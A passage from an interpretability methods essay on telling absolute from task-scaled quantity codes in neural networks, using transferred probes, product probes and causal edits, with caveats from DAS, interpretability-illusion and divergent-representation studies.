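An intermediate slope can also come from a mix of two codes, one absolute and one fully scaled to the task. Suppose one activation is s/100 and another is s/max. The two are identical when max is 100, so training a probe only on that condition can't separate them, and a penalty on large weights leads to equal weights on both. When max falls to 40, the probe's readings have a slope of (1 + 2.5)/2 = 1.75, even though the layer contains a perfect absolute code.

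A probe trained on several contexts would find the first activation. If it also works in contexts left out of its training, the layer contains at least one direction that encodes s on the same scale in all these contexts. Whether a probe trained in one context transfers to others is a separate question that is also worth asking.

The contexts still have to vary enough. Yuchi and colleagues attribute the high accuracy of their number probes on fixed-format prompts to overfitting to that format.

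Absolute and relative codes might well occur together. *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations* describes a brain-inspired network trained on the numbers 1 to 9. After training, one dimension of one layer's activity followed the number, and another followed its distance from the midpoint of the set. The second dimension may not be a relative code, because a single number line bent into an arch would also have one axis that follows the number and one that follows its distance from the middle. Researchers could check by testing the numbers 5 to 13, since the reference point of a relative code would move from 5 to 9.

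### Recover the quantity from the code and the scale

Failed transfer doesn't show that the network has lost the absolute length. If the layer also encodes max, the length is still there as

s = x · max.

A linear probe can't multiply x by max (for example, 0.75 × 40 = 30), so researchers can train one probe for x and another for max, multiply their predictions, and test the product on a value of max absent from the training data. The new value matters because a flexible nonlinear probe could memorise a separate scale for each context it was trained on.

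If the layer encodes the logarithms of both numbers, a linear probe can recover ln s in every context without multiplying, because ln s = ln x + ln max. A rescaled code can therefore pass or fail a linear test depending on whether it is logarithmic.

A bar of length 12 when the longest bar is 40 and a bar of length 30 when the longest is 100 are a useful pair to test, since both have the code 0.3. If a probe can't tell them apart, the layer may have merged them, but a probe that succeeds may only be detecting the longest bar, which is visible in the picture. The product probe's success therefore shows that absolute length can be recovered, but not that the network computes it.

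### Edit the code and predict the size of the effect

An intervention tests how later layers read the code. Suppose they undo the scaling by multiplying x by max. The network's reported length is then y = max · x, so adding 0.1 to x changes the report by

0.1 · max,

which is 4 units when max is 40 and 10 units when max is 100. If the later layers instead use a fixed rule such as y = 100x, the same edit changes the report by 10 units in both contexts. The stimulation experiments on monkeys' value neurons relied on similar reasoning.

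Equal edit effects in both contexts are ambiguous on their own, because an absolute code with a fixed readout and a scaled code with a fixed rule both produce them. The network's answers without edits provide a further check. A network with a scaled code and the fixed rule y = 100x would report a bar of 30 as 75 when the maximum is 40. If the code is scaled, the answers are correct in both contexts and the edits still have equal effects, the answer must depend on something besides the edited code.

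Partial scaling allows a more demanding test. If x = s/max^γ and later layers undo the scaling exactly, an edit of the same size should have 2.5^γ times the effect in the context where max is 100. The slope of the transferred probe is also 2.5^γ, so if that slope is 1.6, the edit should have 1.6 times the effect there.

The edit should change the activations as a real change in length would. Moving them along the probe's weights often doesn't do this. Suppose one activation is x + z and another is z, where z is an unrelated feature. The probe needs weights of 1 and −1 to recover x. A real change in x affects only the first activation, but an edit along these weights also changes the second, and therefore z. Researchers can instead subtract the average activations for bars of 20 from those for bars of 30, with max at 100 for both, and add the difference. This raises x by 0.1 without relying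 on the probe.

If a network chooses between options instead of reporting a number, the researcher can measure how much longer a comparison bar must be after the edit for the network to be equally likely to choose either bar. This converts the effect back into units of length.

Huang and Liu's experiments show why a study should predict the size of an effect as well as its direction. They predicted which changes to their Qwen3-4B neuron would make 17 more likely relative to 23, and were right for 34 of 36 changes across 18 prompts. But the predictions also held for 20 of 36 changes to a control neuron, matched for how much its edit changed the layer's output. The control's average effect was only about a tenth as large. The final answer can also be too coarse a measure. On one new prompt, editing the original neuron affected the probabilities even though every answer remained 17.

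In another experiment, Huang and Liu made two changes that had similar immediate effects on the prediction of the next digit but different final effects. The difference almost disappeared when they held the output of certain later layers constant. So an edit to the bar network might have a larger effect when max is 100 because of later processing unrelated to undoing the scale. One control is to edit an unrelated feature by the same amount in both contexts and see whether the effect of that edit also changes. Another is to test more contexts. A network that restores the scale should shift its report by 6 units when max is 60 and by 40 when max is 400.

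### Learned directions can exaggerate an effect

Researchers often find the direction to edit by training it to have the effect they are looking for. In distributed alignment search (DAS), for example, they train a direction so that copying its value from one input to another changes the output accordingly. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compared copying the value along such directions with copying the whole activation at the same place, which requires no training.

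Copying only some activations can have a larger effect than copying all of them. Suppose copying raises each of two activations by 1, and the output is three times the first minus the second. Copying both raises the output by 2, but copying only the first raises it by 3. A training method that rewards larger effects will tend to select the first activation and leave out the second, which reduces the effect.

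In a test with film reviews, intervening on a DAS direction in the last activations of Qwen2.5-0.5B changed the model's answer about three times as much as replacing the whole review did. This excess came largely from the training objective, which rewarded larger effects. Most of it disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of replacing the review.

If a learned direction exaggerates the effect of an edit, it could change the conclusion of a test of scaling. Suppose later layers use the fixed rule y = 40x, so an accurate edit would shift the report by 4 units in both contexts. If the learned direction exaggerated the effect 2.5 times where the maximum is 100 and not at all where it is 40, the shifts would be 10 and 4 units, the same as if the network restored the scale.

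To guard against this, researchers can compare each edit with a whole-activation swap in the same context. Adding 0.1 to x should have about the same effect as copying in the activation of a bar longer by a tenth of max. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the ratio of the two effects. If the whole-activation swap has no effect, they advise against treating a learned effect as evidence of use. Copying the activation at a single place can miss information that the network spreads over several places, so they also try the swap together with one other part of the input.

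They also recommend repeating the edit with attention frozen, so that later layers attend to the same places as before the edit. In the film review test, the learned direction at one word had 8.5 times the effect of the whole-activation swap. Freezing attention removed 89 per cent of the direction's effect, which means the direction worked mainly by changing where the model attended.

### Inactive directions can become active

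Comparing sizes misses some misleading directions. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example with three hidden activations. For an input number x, the activations are (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second activation plus the third. The output therefore always equals x and comes entirely from the third activation. The first activation varies with x but has no effect on the output, and the second would affect the output if it varied, but it is always 0.

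Suppose a researcher copies the value along the direction halfway between the first two activations, from an input of 3 into an input of 1. The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. The edit looks completely successful because it has the same effect on the output as copying all three activations. But it doesn't change the third activation, which is the one the network actually uses.

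Makelov and colleagues propose removing the part of the direction that doesn't affect later layers and repeating the edit. In the toy network, this leaves only the second activation, which is 0 for both inputs, so the effect disappears. They found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, in a task where the model has to choose the right one of two names to complete a sentence. Copying a learned direction in one block of hidden units reduced the model's preference for the right name by 47 per cent, but by only 14 per cent after they removed the part that doesn't affect later layers. Copying the whole block slightly strengthened the preference.

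Researchers disagree about whether such effects are illusions. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that the effects could be evidence of real but latent causal structure. An inactive pathway may show what a network could be made to do, but it can't show which scale the network uses for ordinary inputs.

### Edited activations may never occur naturally

An edit can also produce a combination of activations that no real input would. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that three common methods produce activations that measurably differ from natural ones. These methods include distributed alignment search (DAS) and adding the average difference between two classes' activations. The differences are harmless to many conclusions if they don't affect later layers. Otherwise, they can activate parts of the network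 that natural inputs leave inactive.

In one of their toy networks, an edit meant to change class B into class A succeeds in one case only by activating a unit that no natural input activates. After the edit, the network answers A, as intended, when a separate context signal is below 0.75, but it answers C when the signal is between 0.75 and 1. No natural input produces C at those signal values. A researcher comparing the two contexts could mistake this result for evidence that the network normally reads its code differently in each.

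Some of these cases are easy to avoid with the bars. Adding 0.1 to a code of 0.95 would describe a bar longer than the longest one in the picture, so edits should keep x between 0 and 1. Researchers can also copy an activation from another context instead of constructing a new one. For example, they could copy the activation for a bar of 30 where max is 100 into a picture with a bar of 30 where max is 40. If the code is absolute, the report stays at 30. If the code is s/max, x falls from 0.75 to 0.3, and a network that multiplies by 40 reports 12. A code of 0.3 is natural in both contexts, since a bar of 12 produces it where max is 40. But if the copied activation also contains max, the report may stay at 30 even though the code is scaled.

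Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far edited activations are from natural ones and testing each edit in several contexts. In their simulations, directions trained to keep edited activations close to natural ones transferred better to new groups of classes than directions trained only on the output. Keeping edited activations close to natural ones lowers but doesn't eliminate the risk of activating an unused pathway.

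### Which conclusions do the results permit?

The table assumes that the probes have passed the usual controls and that the edits have similar effects to natural swaps. The slopes are for a probe trained where max is 100 and applied where it is 40.

| Transferred probe | Other results | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Same readings in every context | Equal edits have equal effects | The network uses an absolute code in the contexts tested |
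| Same readings in every context | Edits have no effect | The layer contains an absolute code, but there is no evidence that the network uses it |
| Slope of 2.5 | Effects are proportional to max | The code is scaled, and later layers restore the scale |
| Slope of 2.5 | Effects are equal, and answers are wrong in some contexts | The code is scaled, and later layers read it with a fixed rule |
| Slope of 2.5 | Effects are equal, but answers are correct | The code is scaled, and the answer also depends on something else |
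| Slope between 1 and 2.5 | A probe trained on several contexts works in new ones | The layer contains an absolute code, possibly alongside a scaled one |
| Slope between 1 and 2.5 | No single linear probe works in every context, but one form of partial scaling predicts the new slopes | The code is partly scaled in that form |
| Slope of 1 with an offset | The offset follows the agent's position | The code uses relative coordinates |
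| Low correlation | A new probe works in the new context | The information remains, but the code has changed |
| Low correlation | New linear and nonlinear probes also fail | There is no evidence that the layer contains the information, though an untested form of code remains possible |
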